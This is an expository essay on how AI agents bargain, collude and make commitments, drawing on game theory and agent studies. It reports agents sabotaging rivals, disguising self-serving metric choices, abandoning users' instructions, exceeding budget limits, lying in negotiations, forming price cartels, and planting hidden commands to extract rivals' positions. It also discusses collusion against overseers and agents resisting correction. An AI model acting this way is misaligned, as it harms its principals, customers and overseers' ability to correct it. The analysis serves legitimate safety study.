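Referral can give agents less reason to make concessions, because they expect somebody else to decide. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), an authority and four interested parties negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, and the authority decided whatever they left open. Agents without structured notes left the decision to the authority in 314 of 315 runs.

When agents kept their own short notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in agreement. Agents could therefore reach a deal even when a ruling was possible. But a ruling was possible in every run, so we can't tell how much this discouraged the agents that failed to agree.

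### A tournament to pick the winner

Anthropic reports that in several runs of the server experiment, copies of Mythos 5 proposed and ran a tournament comparing the program's performance in each language. The losers let the winner keep the codebase.

The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and one reasoning trace contained a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

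The choice of measure can matter more than the contest itself. Suppose Rust has a 90% chance of winning a test of running speed, and Go has a 90% chance of winning a test of compile speed. Whoever picks the test then largely decides the winner. It would be fairer to have each agent name one measure and pick among them at random, or to let someone with no stake in the result set the test.

Even a biased tournament is better than sabotage, because it leaves a working program. Surprisingly, the losers kept their word, though an agent that cared only about its own language would have had reason to resume the fight. Agents with conflicting final values might be less willing to accept a loss.

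But the Go and TypeScript agents also gave up on the instructions of their users, who had asked for a particular language, not whichever one won a performance test.

### When may an agent give up its principal's aim?

Instructions usually leave a lot unsaid. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy new shoes and obviously also cares about size and price. Similarly, someone who asks for a Go version presumably doesn't want the agent to sabotage colleagues to get it. But they might still reject a Rust version, since they may have nobody on staff who can maintain it.

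An agent therefore needs less authority to agree to a truce than to concede. If the Go agent stops killing Rust processes, its principal can still tell it to continue the migration tomorrow. The principal loses that choice if the Go agent concedes and the Rust agent deletes the Go code. The Go agent can usually accept a truce on its own authority and ask its principal before conceding.

Asking takes time, so it isn't worthwhile for every small concession. Suppose the Go agent estimates a 30% chance that its principal would object to a concession. The principal would lose 20 units of value from an unwanted concession and 2 from waiting for an answer. Conceding without asking has an expected loss of 6, so the agent should ask. If the chance of an objection were only 5%, the expected loss would be 1 and the agent could go ahead. Waiting does far more harm while a rival is deleting files, which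 is another reason to arrange the truce first.

The agent could also accept terms subject to approval, as diplomats sign treaties that a parliament must ratify. Its rival can't fully rely on the terms until they are approved, but it knows what is on offer.

Some agents exceed even explicit limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents a maximum budget and told them to reject anything above it. The violation rate was 6.3% for GPT-3.5, 11.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2% for GPT-4.1. These models are now old. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mostly newer models. Nine kept to their walk-away point at least 99% of the time, and the worst did so 95% of the time. Even these failure rates are too high to rely on the model alone for large sums, so a payment system should reject purchases over the limit.

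Asking a human is simplest when both principals work for the same organisation, because someone above them can choose a language. If they don't, asking only moves the dispute to the principals, but that can still help because people can change the aims, offer money or rely on a contract.

If only the Go agent's principal replies, the answer will probably be Go, so the agents should send both principals the same summary and keep the truce until both have replied. If the principals want the fight to continue, as the two states in the SIPRI researchers' example might, faithful agents can't settle it for them. They can only pass on offers and refuse to use the worst methods.

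### How well do agents bargain for their principals?

A principal who lets an agent settle also risks getting a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings, with a budget of $100 each. After interviewing each person for less than ten minutes, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They never checked a deal with the people they represented, and one person ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way.

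The company also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

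People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. If people can't tell that their agent has bargained badly, complaints won't correct the problem.

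Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling, or on prices after accounting for higher asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which instructions mattered more. The 253 competitors wrote prompts for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini, and the agents held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with friendlier prompts reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from the deals they reached. These results don't necessarily conflict, because competitors had days to refine their prompts and nobody could gain an advantage by using a better model.

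The agent that claimed the most value in the competition hid commands in its messages that made rivals reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed for terms at least as good as those positions allowed. This trick wouldn't work on people. Its opponents gave it some of the worst ratings of any agent. An agent that wants to exchange honest information before a conflict has to guard against hidden commands, because a rival that learns its lowest acceptable offer can refuse to offer anything better.

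Other studies also find large differences between models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), leading models reached deals 86–98% of the time, but the share of the gains they won varied by up to 50 percentage points. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, weaker models received about 9.5% less when selling to DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself. Their profits would have fallen by a larger percentage, since their costs stayed the same. Weaker buyers paid about 2% more.

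*PieArena* compared models with trained business students. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains on average. In a job negotiation with several issues, it took 46.2%, which was not significantly different from an even split. The best models were also good at finding joint gains. In a similar job negotiation, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the possible total, compared with 87% for pairs of students and 80% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. So the poor trading that Cosentino and colleagues found is not universal.

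Some of this success may come from lying. Another language model judged that Grok 4 lied about 11% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 40%. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share. Many models lied more when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

A high rate of agreement, such as the 98.9% in Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, can therefore hide very unequal terms. These bargainers could not attack each other, but an agent that bargains badly over a bicycle may also accept a truce on bad terms, and its principal may never find out.

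### Agreements at other people's expense

Sometimes both principals gain from a deal because somebody else loses. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

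Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board of listings. In economic theory, sellers can keep prices high without talking because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, anyone who slightly undercuts the rest gets all the sales, but only until the others see this and cut their own prices, after which nobody makes a profit.

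Suppose n sellers share a total profit of 1 per round, and each values the next round at δ times the current one. A seller who keeps the price high earns 1/n per round, worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) in total, while one who undercuts earns about 1 once and nothing afterwards. Sellers therefore have no reason to undercut if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight, so a silent cartel is harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows.

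Matching prices do not prove collusion, however, because fierce competition would also bring identical sellers to the same price, just above wholesale. Anthropic doesn't report how far above wholesale the matched prices stayed, which would help distinguish collusion from competition. The agents were also all Claude models, which often make the same choices anyway. A cartel of different companies' models may be less stable, like the one that GPT-5.6 Sol undercut in the San Francisco vending simulation.

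It may be hard to train agents to settle disputes without also teaching them to collude. An agent that proposes an end to sabotage on a server is asking rivals to stop hurting each other, and so is one that proposes an end to a price war. But customers benefit from price wars. An agent that has learned to avoid all conflict may also avoid competition.

Training agents to be tougher has risks. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says Anthropic attributed Claude's lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena partly to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' tests only partly support this, because Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often. Anderson also worries that agents trained to resist exploitation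 may cling to their current goals and become harder for people to correct.

Agents can also be too willing to give up their goals. Some developers train models to assist other agents. OpenAI believes this training made its agents more likely to defer to each other when a group of them attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The losers of the Mythos 5 tournaments dropped their tasks for a fairly harmless agreement, but agents that readily drop their tasks could be drawn into a harmful one.

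Developers could allow agents to promise not to damage each other's work, but forbid them to fix prices or divide up customers. This would be better than banning messages between agents, which would take away their best means of ending a fight on a server and might not stop sellers from matching prices by watching each other. Agents could also keep a record of every agreement for their principals and regulators to inspect. In a market, rivals should see less than regulators do, because the public price board gave sellers all the information they needed to match prices.

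## Can AI agents prove what they will do?

An agent won't accept even good terms if it knows the other would gain by breaking them. Fearon's gunslingers fail to make peace for this reason. Unlike gunslingers, software agents are controlled by programs, so an agent may be able to show its program to its rival, which could then check how the agent will behave.

To cooperate, which here means holding back from an attack, the agents need *conditional commitments*, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. Showing a program that always cooperates doesn't help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the Rust agent has bound itself to cooperate, the Go agent gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it defects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

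The idea of conditional commitment is older than AI agents. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Schelling wrote in 1956 that a bargainer must commit to "a conditional choice", and Howard applied such commitments to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1971. As an example of how governments could use them, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a climate bill that binds a country to certain policies only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

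### A program that cooperates with its copy

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get −1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on the better one.

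Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. Suppose two developers write the same rule, but one adds a comment or renames a variable. Each program will defect because the other's text is not identical, although both would have cooperated with an exact copy. Developers could agree on a standard text, but an agent that updated its program before the others did would end up in mutual defection with all of them.

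### Cooperating on proof

A program can instead search for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defect if it finds none. No opponent can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it's hard to see how two copies could cooperate, because the first needs a proof that the second will cooperate, which depends on whether the second finds a proof that the first will, and so on.

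As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain, two copies do cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". Logicians can construct a sentence S that refers to itself and means "if S has a proof, then P is true". The argument then runs as follows:

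1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one.
2. S, together with the fact that S has a proof, implies P. So P has a proof too.
3. The program searches for a proof of P, finds it and cooperates. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S has a proof, then P is true. This is exactly what S means, so these steps are a proof of S.
5. S therefore does have a proof, and by steps 1 to 3 the program cooperates with its copy.

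The program looks for a proof about behaviour, so exact wording no longer matters. But the outcome depends heavily on what the program does when it finds no proof. For example, a more trusting program might cooperate unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program both defect, because the five steps also work with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

The trusting program also loses to the suspicious one. Duclaux and colleagues proved this, settling an open problem. The two programs are mirror images, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof that one is searching for into a proof of the same length that the other is searching for. Either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the suspicious program would have proved that its opponent cooperates when that opponent in fact defects, which is impossible. So both searches fail, the suspicious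 program defects and the trusting one cooperates.

Another limit is that proving an opponent will cooperate may take too long. Suppose the Go agent's program cooperates with everyone except one known attacker, and searches for a proof that its opponent is that attacker. The Rust agent's program is not the attacker, so the search will fail and the Go program will cooperate. But to know this in advance, the Rust program must prove that the search will fail. That proof may be too long for it to consider in the time it has, so it may defect against a peaceful opponent. Duclaux and colleagues trace such cases to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

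### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could also simulate its opponent to see what the opponent will do. If two programs do this to each other, neither ever finishes, because each simulation contains another. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates with a small probability without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

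Suppose the program cooperates outright with probability 5%. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations runs about 20 programs deep on average before one of them cooperates outright. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back up to the real players. Against an opponent that always defects, the program defects 95% of the time, so the opponent gets −1.9 on average, compared with −1 if it had cooperated. With these payoffs, defecting is worse than cooperating as long as the probability of cooperating outright is below one-half.

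This method needs a complete working copy of the opponent. It also fails if the opponent can tell a simulation from the real game, because it could cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards. For this reason, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, hide from each program how deep in the chain it is. Hiding this from a language model would be harder. Fable 5, for example, recognised that its vending business was a simulation and sometimes used this as an excuse.

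### Revealing a secret on conditions

Conditional commitments could also help when agents fight because of hidden information. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point.

Suppose the Go agent on the server is strong but can prove it only by letting the Rust agent inspect its system. The inspection would also reveal which of the Go agent's two services has a security hole. The Rust agent gains 0.1 if it attacks the vulnerable service and loses 0.2 if it attacks the other one. Guessing would lose it 0.05 on average, so it leaves both services alone unless an inspection shows it which one to attack. The Go agent may therefore keep its strength secret, and the two may fight because the Rust agent thinks the Go agent is weak and demands too much.

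A conditional commitment can solve this. The Go agent's program reveals its information only if the Rust agent's program will accept the agreed terms and leave the hole alone. Otherwise, it fights. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments like these let agents reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure if the other kept its secrets and tried to punish it. These outcomes include ones that waste nothing.

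In ordinary bargaining, a weak agent gains by claiming to be strong, so the terms have to make lying unprofitable. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that this can make agents miss deals that would benefit both. When the rival checks the claim, a weak agent can't pass as strong, and it loses the deal if it refuses the check. The terms can therefore depend on its actual strength without having to give it a reason to be honest.

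For this to work, each agent has to verify the other's private information and what the other's program would do in every case, including cases that never arise, such as meeting an agent that refuses inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how programs could do this with a version of Oesterheld's method. Programs using this method have a small chance of cooperating outright, which leaves some room for cheating. If that chance is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 1, an agent can gain at most about 0.02 by deviating.

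An agent that shares its code may give away its secrets before the other side has revealed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for decisions separate from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that releases only what their commitments allow and deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak more. Even with these safeguards, the theorem allows many outcomes, including wasteful ones, and doesn't specify which the agents should choose. The agents could also fail to understand each other's commitments if their developers haven't coordinated. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency their result requires.

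### The race to commit first

Agents that can read each other's programs still have to choose their own programs first. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the danger with two assistants arranging a meeting. Each assistant's principal prefers a different time, and meeting then is worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. If the assistants name different times, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

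An assistant could use a flexible program, which gives way only to a stubborn rival, one that always insists on its own time. But always insisting scores 3 against a flexible rival and 0 against a stubborn one, while giving way scores 1 against either, so an assistant does better to insist if it thinks the chance of a flexible rival is above one-third. If both assistants reason like this, both insist and nobody meets, even though each could read the other's program perfectly.

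*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that the same temptation also makes agents hurry. In the game of Chicken, an agent that binds itself to attack gets 1 if its rival then gives way, but −10 if the rival has bound itself too. An agent that waits gets −1 if its rival has bound itself, and 0 if neither has and both hold back. An agent therefore does better to bind itself if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that its rival has already done so. Early on, both agents may think the chance is that low.

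Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by the consequences they expect. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and gives in to any threat it believes. The outcome depends less on which agent commits first than on which one learns of the other's commitment before choosing. If the Rust agent studies its rival and learns that the rival will never back down, the Rust agent will give in, so it would have done better to commit before looking.

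This gives each agent a reason to commit while it still knows little about its rival or about bargaining. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

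An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which neither agent has to be so ignorant. Two AIs can each create a successor that will always demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. During that delay, both may create such a successor.

### Can agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents might not see the disaster coming, because an agent that thinks longer lets the others commit first. The agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits by committing before the others do.

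Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI agents might ruin each other with rash commitments, even though people seldom do. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI agent might only have to change its code. An AI agent may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats where no authority restrains them. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

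Perhaps the most promising reply is for agents to make unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one has committed to demanding $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can accept with a probability just below five-sixths. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so an agent that expects this response has no reason to commit to demanding $6.

However, agents can disagree about what is fair. If each thinks it deserves $6 and the other deserves only $4, each will accept a demand for $6 slightly less than two-thirds of the time. More than a third of their negotiations will fail, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. The policy also can't deter a rival that committed before learning about it.

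An agent could also commit before looking at its rival, so that the rival's commitment can't influence it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally defended this idea, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw four days later. The author still made the much weaker claim that the idea might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

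A cooling-off period might help more. Each commitment would be provisional for a fixed time, and the agent would then confirm or withdraw it depending on what the others had decided. Two drivers who had both thrown out their steering wheels could get them back. But someone would have to enforce the waiting period, and agents might race to confirm first instead. If agents can't reliably avoid incompatible commitments, they might still be able to limit the damage, which is the purpose of safe Pareto improvements.

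### Language models that see each other's code

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can test some of these ideas directly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

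The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It still got 84% right when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it wasn't relying only on helpful names. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. But people had written these programs to play a game, and a rival that wanted to hide an attack could write much more misleading code.

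Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each run, an agent wrote a new program ten times, after seeing its opponent's previous one. Every program could also read its current opponent's code while it played. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others had to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group were allowed to deceive.

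Agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used misleading code, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers also calculated which agents would spread if those with higher scores became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a population of honest agents or a population of deceptive ones could last. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents that only maximised their score took over.

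These agents did not need program equilibrium to cooperate. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, relying on the opponent's past moves instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Such strategies work without access to the opponent's code, and the models' training data probably included them. These strategies would also be of little use on a server where the first attack could decide the outcome.

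### What can a language model show its rival?

An agent that runs on a language model could show its rival the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. But nobody can yet tell from these numbers whether the agent will keep a promise in a particular dispute. Duclaux and colleagues call their programs toys compared with such models, and hope that research on how neural networks work internally will narrow the gap between the two.

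Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation, however. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations drawn from eight programs that had only partial information about their opponents. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, every population reached full cooperation if the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but none did at 47%. When they required 50% confidence, removing 7% or 14% was enough, depending on the kind of information. When they required certainty, they needed complete information.

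These thresholds apply to a list of eight known programs, and a real agent has no complete list of possible rivals. The programs also couldn't lie about what they were. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, and neither randomises, partial information leaves the equilibrium outcomes the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect.

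An agent that shows its rival a prompt with the instruction "never sabotage other agents" has not proved that it will comply. Its operator could run the agent with a different prompt, replace the model, or start a second copy without the restriction. If the rival would see the same prompt in each case, the prompt gives the rival no reason to cooperate. Testing the agent beforehand has the same weakness if the agent can tell a test from a real dispute.

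Duclaux and colleagues study transparency partly to prevent cooperation between AI systems, because some safety methods rely on these systems checking each other and fail if they collude. The information that would let two agents stop fighting over a server could also help them deceive their overseers.

### Checking which program is running

Hardware can solve part of the problem. In *remote attestation*, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a built-in key. If the Rust agent's fingerprint matches that of a model and prompt the Go agent has already inspected, the Go agent can be fairly sure this chip is running them. It still has to trust the chip's maker, and it can't use one machine's fingerprint to check copies of the Rust agent on other machines.

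Even a perfect fingerprint would identify the agent without showing what it will do. Jensen and colleagues found that a model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent can also change its behaviour after reading something new, as Ash did when an outsider edited its rules.

Current agents may be better able to prove what they will do by committing through a program simpler than a language model. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions that AIs could make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. On the server, the Rust agent and the Go agent could write a short script that tests both versions and deploys the winner. An administrator would then remove both agents' access and give only the script the right to deploy. Each agent would have to understand only the script, not the other's neural network.

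*Smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions when certain conditions are met, could do something similar with payments. But a script or contract can enforce only what it controls. If the Rust agent keeps a second administrator account, it can still delete the winning program, so the Go agent must be able to check that no such account exists.

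## Can the damage be limited if negotiation fails?

Two agents that have bound themselves to incompatible demands can still avoid a fight if they agreed beforehand on a less harmful way to settle the dispute. Suppose they are dividing 10 hours of computing time, and a fight would leave each at −10. Before making any demands, they could agree that if their demands conflict, they will hold a harmless contest instead of fighting, such as a coding competition for 2 of the hours, and leave the other 8 unused. If each then insists on 6 hours and they are evenly matched, the contest is worth 1 to each on average.

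As long as this agreement doesn't change what the agents demand, it can't leave either of them worse off. They get the same deal as before if their demands are compatible, and each expects 1 instead of −10 if their demands clash. The agreement is therefore a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have bargained without it.

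An equal split would waste nothing, but it isn't safe in this sense. If one agent would have given in and accepted 4, the other would have got 6 and so loses 1 by agreeing to 5. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives a similar example, in which Alice and Bob can either play Chicken or receive $5 each. We can't say which is better for them without knowing how the game would end.

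The fallback can also be a lottery with the same odds as the fight, like the simulated war between two countries described earlier. It can even be a less destructive fight. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the control over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. They could agree that if talks fail, each will try to seize power without the device.

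### Cheaper failures invite harder demands

The main objection is that agents will demand more if they know a clash will harm them less. Suppose each agent can either insist on 6 or be willing to settle for 4, and each gets 5 if both are willing to settle. An agent that insists gets 1 more than if it were willing to settle when its rival is willing to settle (6 instead of 5), but 14 less when the rival also insists and they fight (−10 instead of 4). If the contest replaces the fight, it gets only 3 less (1 instead of 4).

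In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the contest has these effects:

| | Clash leads to a fight | Clash leads to the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each agent insists | 1 in 15 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance of a clash | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Average payoff to each agent | 4.93 | 4.75 |

The contest makes each clash much less harmful, but clashes become so much more common that both agents end up slightly worse off. A safe Pareto improvement therefore needs a way to keep the agents' demands the same as they would have been without the contest.

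*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies principals who have agents play for them and can jointly change the agents' instructions. In the example, the principals could tell their agents to treat the contest as if it were worth −10. The agents would then have as much reason to avoid a clash as before, so they should make the same demands, and their principals would get the benefit of the contest.

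In this framework, new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they are certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have, and can leave at least one better off. Nobody has to estimate how likely the representatives are to make each choice. Instead, the framework relies on two assumptions:

- Representatives never choose an action if another would serve them better whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
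- Representatives play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure. This means that every action in one game corresponds to an action in the other, and each player's payoffs differ only in scale and starting point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The second assumption is doubtful for language models, because small changes in wording can alter how they play. An agent told to treat a coding competition as a disaster might not bargain like an agent facing a real disaster. Finding suitable instructions can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the problem is NP-complete under specific assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game.

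### Fallbacks between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider agents that choose for themselves and can read each other's programs. Each program contains a default way of bargaining and follows these steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also follows these steps. If not, it bargains in its default way.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both bargained in their default ways.
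3. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part of that improvement.
4. Otherwise, it sticks to the default result.

An agent might still refuse to use such a program because a rival could respond by demanding more. The agent can protect itself by offering the fallback only if the rival demands what it would have demanded if the agent had not used the program. The agent can also choose a fallback that leaves the rival no better off than if the rival had given in completely.

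In the earlier example, two assistants arrange a meeting for principals who prefer different times. Each principal's preferred time is worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third time, worth 1 to each, can serve as a fallback. If the assistants clash, they meet at the third time, and each principal gets the same value as if its assistant had given in.

This limit alone isn't enough. If an assistant gets 1 whether it gives in or clashes, and 3 if its rival gives in, it should always insist, because insisting is never worse and may be better. So the fallback must also apply only if the rival doesn't bargain harder because of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk says one of the published algorithms has this kind of flaw because its fallback is unconditional. The Center thinks the flaw is easy to fix but hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

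DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents would choose programs with fallbacks under certain conditions:

- The agents choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly.
- Each agent is sure that a rival that doesn't accept its fallback won't treat it worse for having offered one.
- An agent that expects to do equally well with or without a fallback chooses to have one.

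The condition that rivals won't demand more from agents with fallbacks seems the most questionable. The argument for it is that a rival that demanded more would lose the fallback, so it would gain nothing. But the Center points out that a rival might not look at the details of each program, and might instead bargain harder with every agent that uses fallbacks.

Agents also have to agree on a fallback, which could restart the original dispute. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a range of fallbacks, and a fixed rule picks one that both accept. Under similar conditions, each agent gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any outcome where neither agent can gain without the other losing. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each agent. They also show that agents may get no more than this.

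### Promises that others can check afterwards

People and governments can't read each other's minds the way programs can read each other's code, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for improvements that need only promises others can check afterwards. Anyone who broke one could then be punished by a court or lose reputation.

In one example, melting ice opens a sea route between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part of the route by sending its navy or making an announcement. Each could also claim the whole route, including the other's waters, but neither normally would, because a country that did so alone would face too much international outrage.

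The countries agree to play a *token game* first. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have promised to then take whatever real actions a public random draw selects, with odds that depend on both choices.

| Choices | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
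| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The draw can produce these higher payoffs because it includes an outcome that the countries would not reach on their own. If both claim the whole route but only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. If the draw gives one country this advantage two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, the first averages 5 and the second averages 2.

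Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the token game has the same structure as the original dispute. By the second assumption above, the countries should make the same choices in it. (The paper gives −5.5 for two navies, but its own formula gives −4. The countries can achieve −4 by tossing a coin between joint control and war.)

If both countries write "navy", they still go to war half the time. They could agree to remove this risk completely, but "navy" would then be safer and both might choose it more often. The token game keeps part of the penalty for a clash so that the countries remain just as careful to avoid one.

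Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises not to use certain actions, and agreements that depend on what each side would otherwise have done. If all sides can credibly reveal what they would have done and bind themselves to act on it, they can find a safe improvement whenever the dispute might otherwise end wastefully. But an agent may find it hard to prove what it would have done.

Token games could suit language-model agents because a log can record both agents' choices, the random draw and what the agents did next. But as with any lottery, the loser may not honour the result, so checking the log afterwards helps only if somebody can punish the agent or its principal, or undo the damage.

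### How often do safe improvements exist?

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 350,000 random two-player games in which each player had three to nine actions.

| What the players can agree on | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| New instructions for their representatives | 6.4% |
| One fixed result | 7.5% |
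| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game in which players can give up some of their own gains | 10.6% |
| A token game with payments between players | 46.3% |

Payments make the largest difference, but in 71% of the last row's games with a safe improvement, the improvement strictly benefits only one player. Both players can gain in about 13% of all games. A player that gains nothing has no reason to refuse such an agreement, but little reason to put effort into reaching it.

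Payments also give the players more to disagree about. When the players wanted different improvements that used token games and payments, one player's favorite gave the other only about 9% of the most it could gain. When the improvements used new instructions for representatives instead, the figure was 46%, although such disagreements were rare.

These percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often AI agents could use those methods. Real disputes aren't random tables of numbers, and payments work only if both sides value the same currency and have enough of it.

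Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose involving an outsider. Suppose two players of Chicken get −9 each if both attack, and their payoffs add up to 6 in every other outcome. They agree never to attack each other in reality and to play a token game instead. If both choose "attack" in the token game, they receive the 6 from a peaceful outcome but pay 24 to the outsider, leaving them with −9 each. An outsider who expects each player to choose "attack" one time in six would pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, for the right to receive that 24. The players share this price and keep it whatever happens in the token game.

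The players fear a clash as much as before, but a clash now transfers money to the outsider instead of destroying something. An arrangement like this is possible in almost any game where some outcomes waste more than others. But the outsider profits from clashes, so it must have no way to cause them. The players must also have made no other commitments before the sale, and they must not learn the price until they have played, since a high price would suggest that the outsider expects a clash.

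### Burning money instead of doing harm

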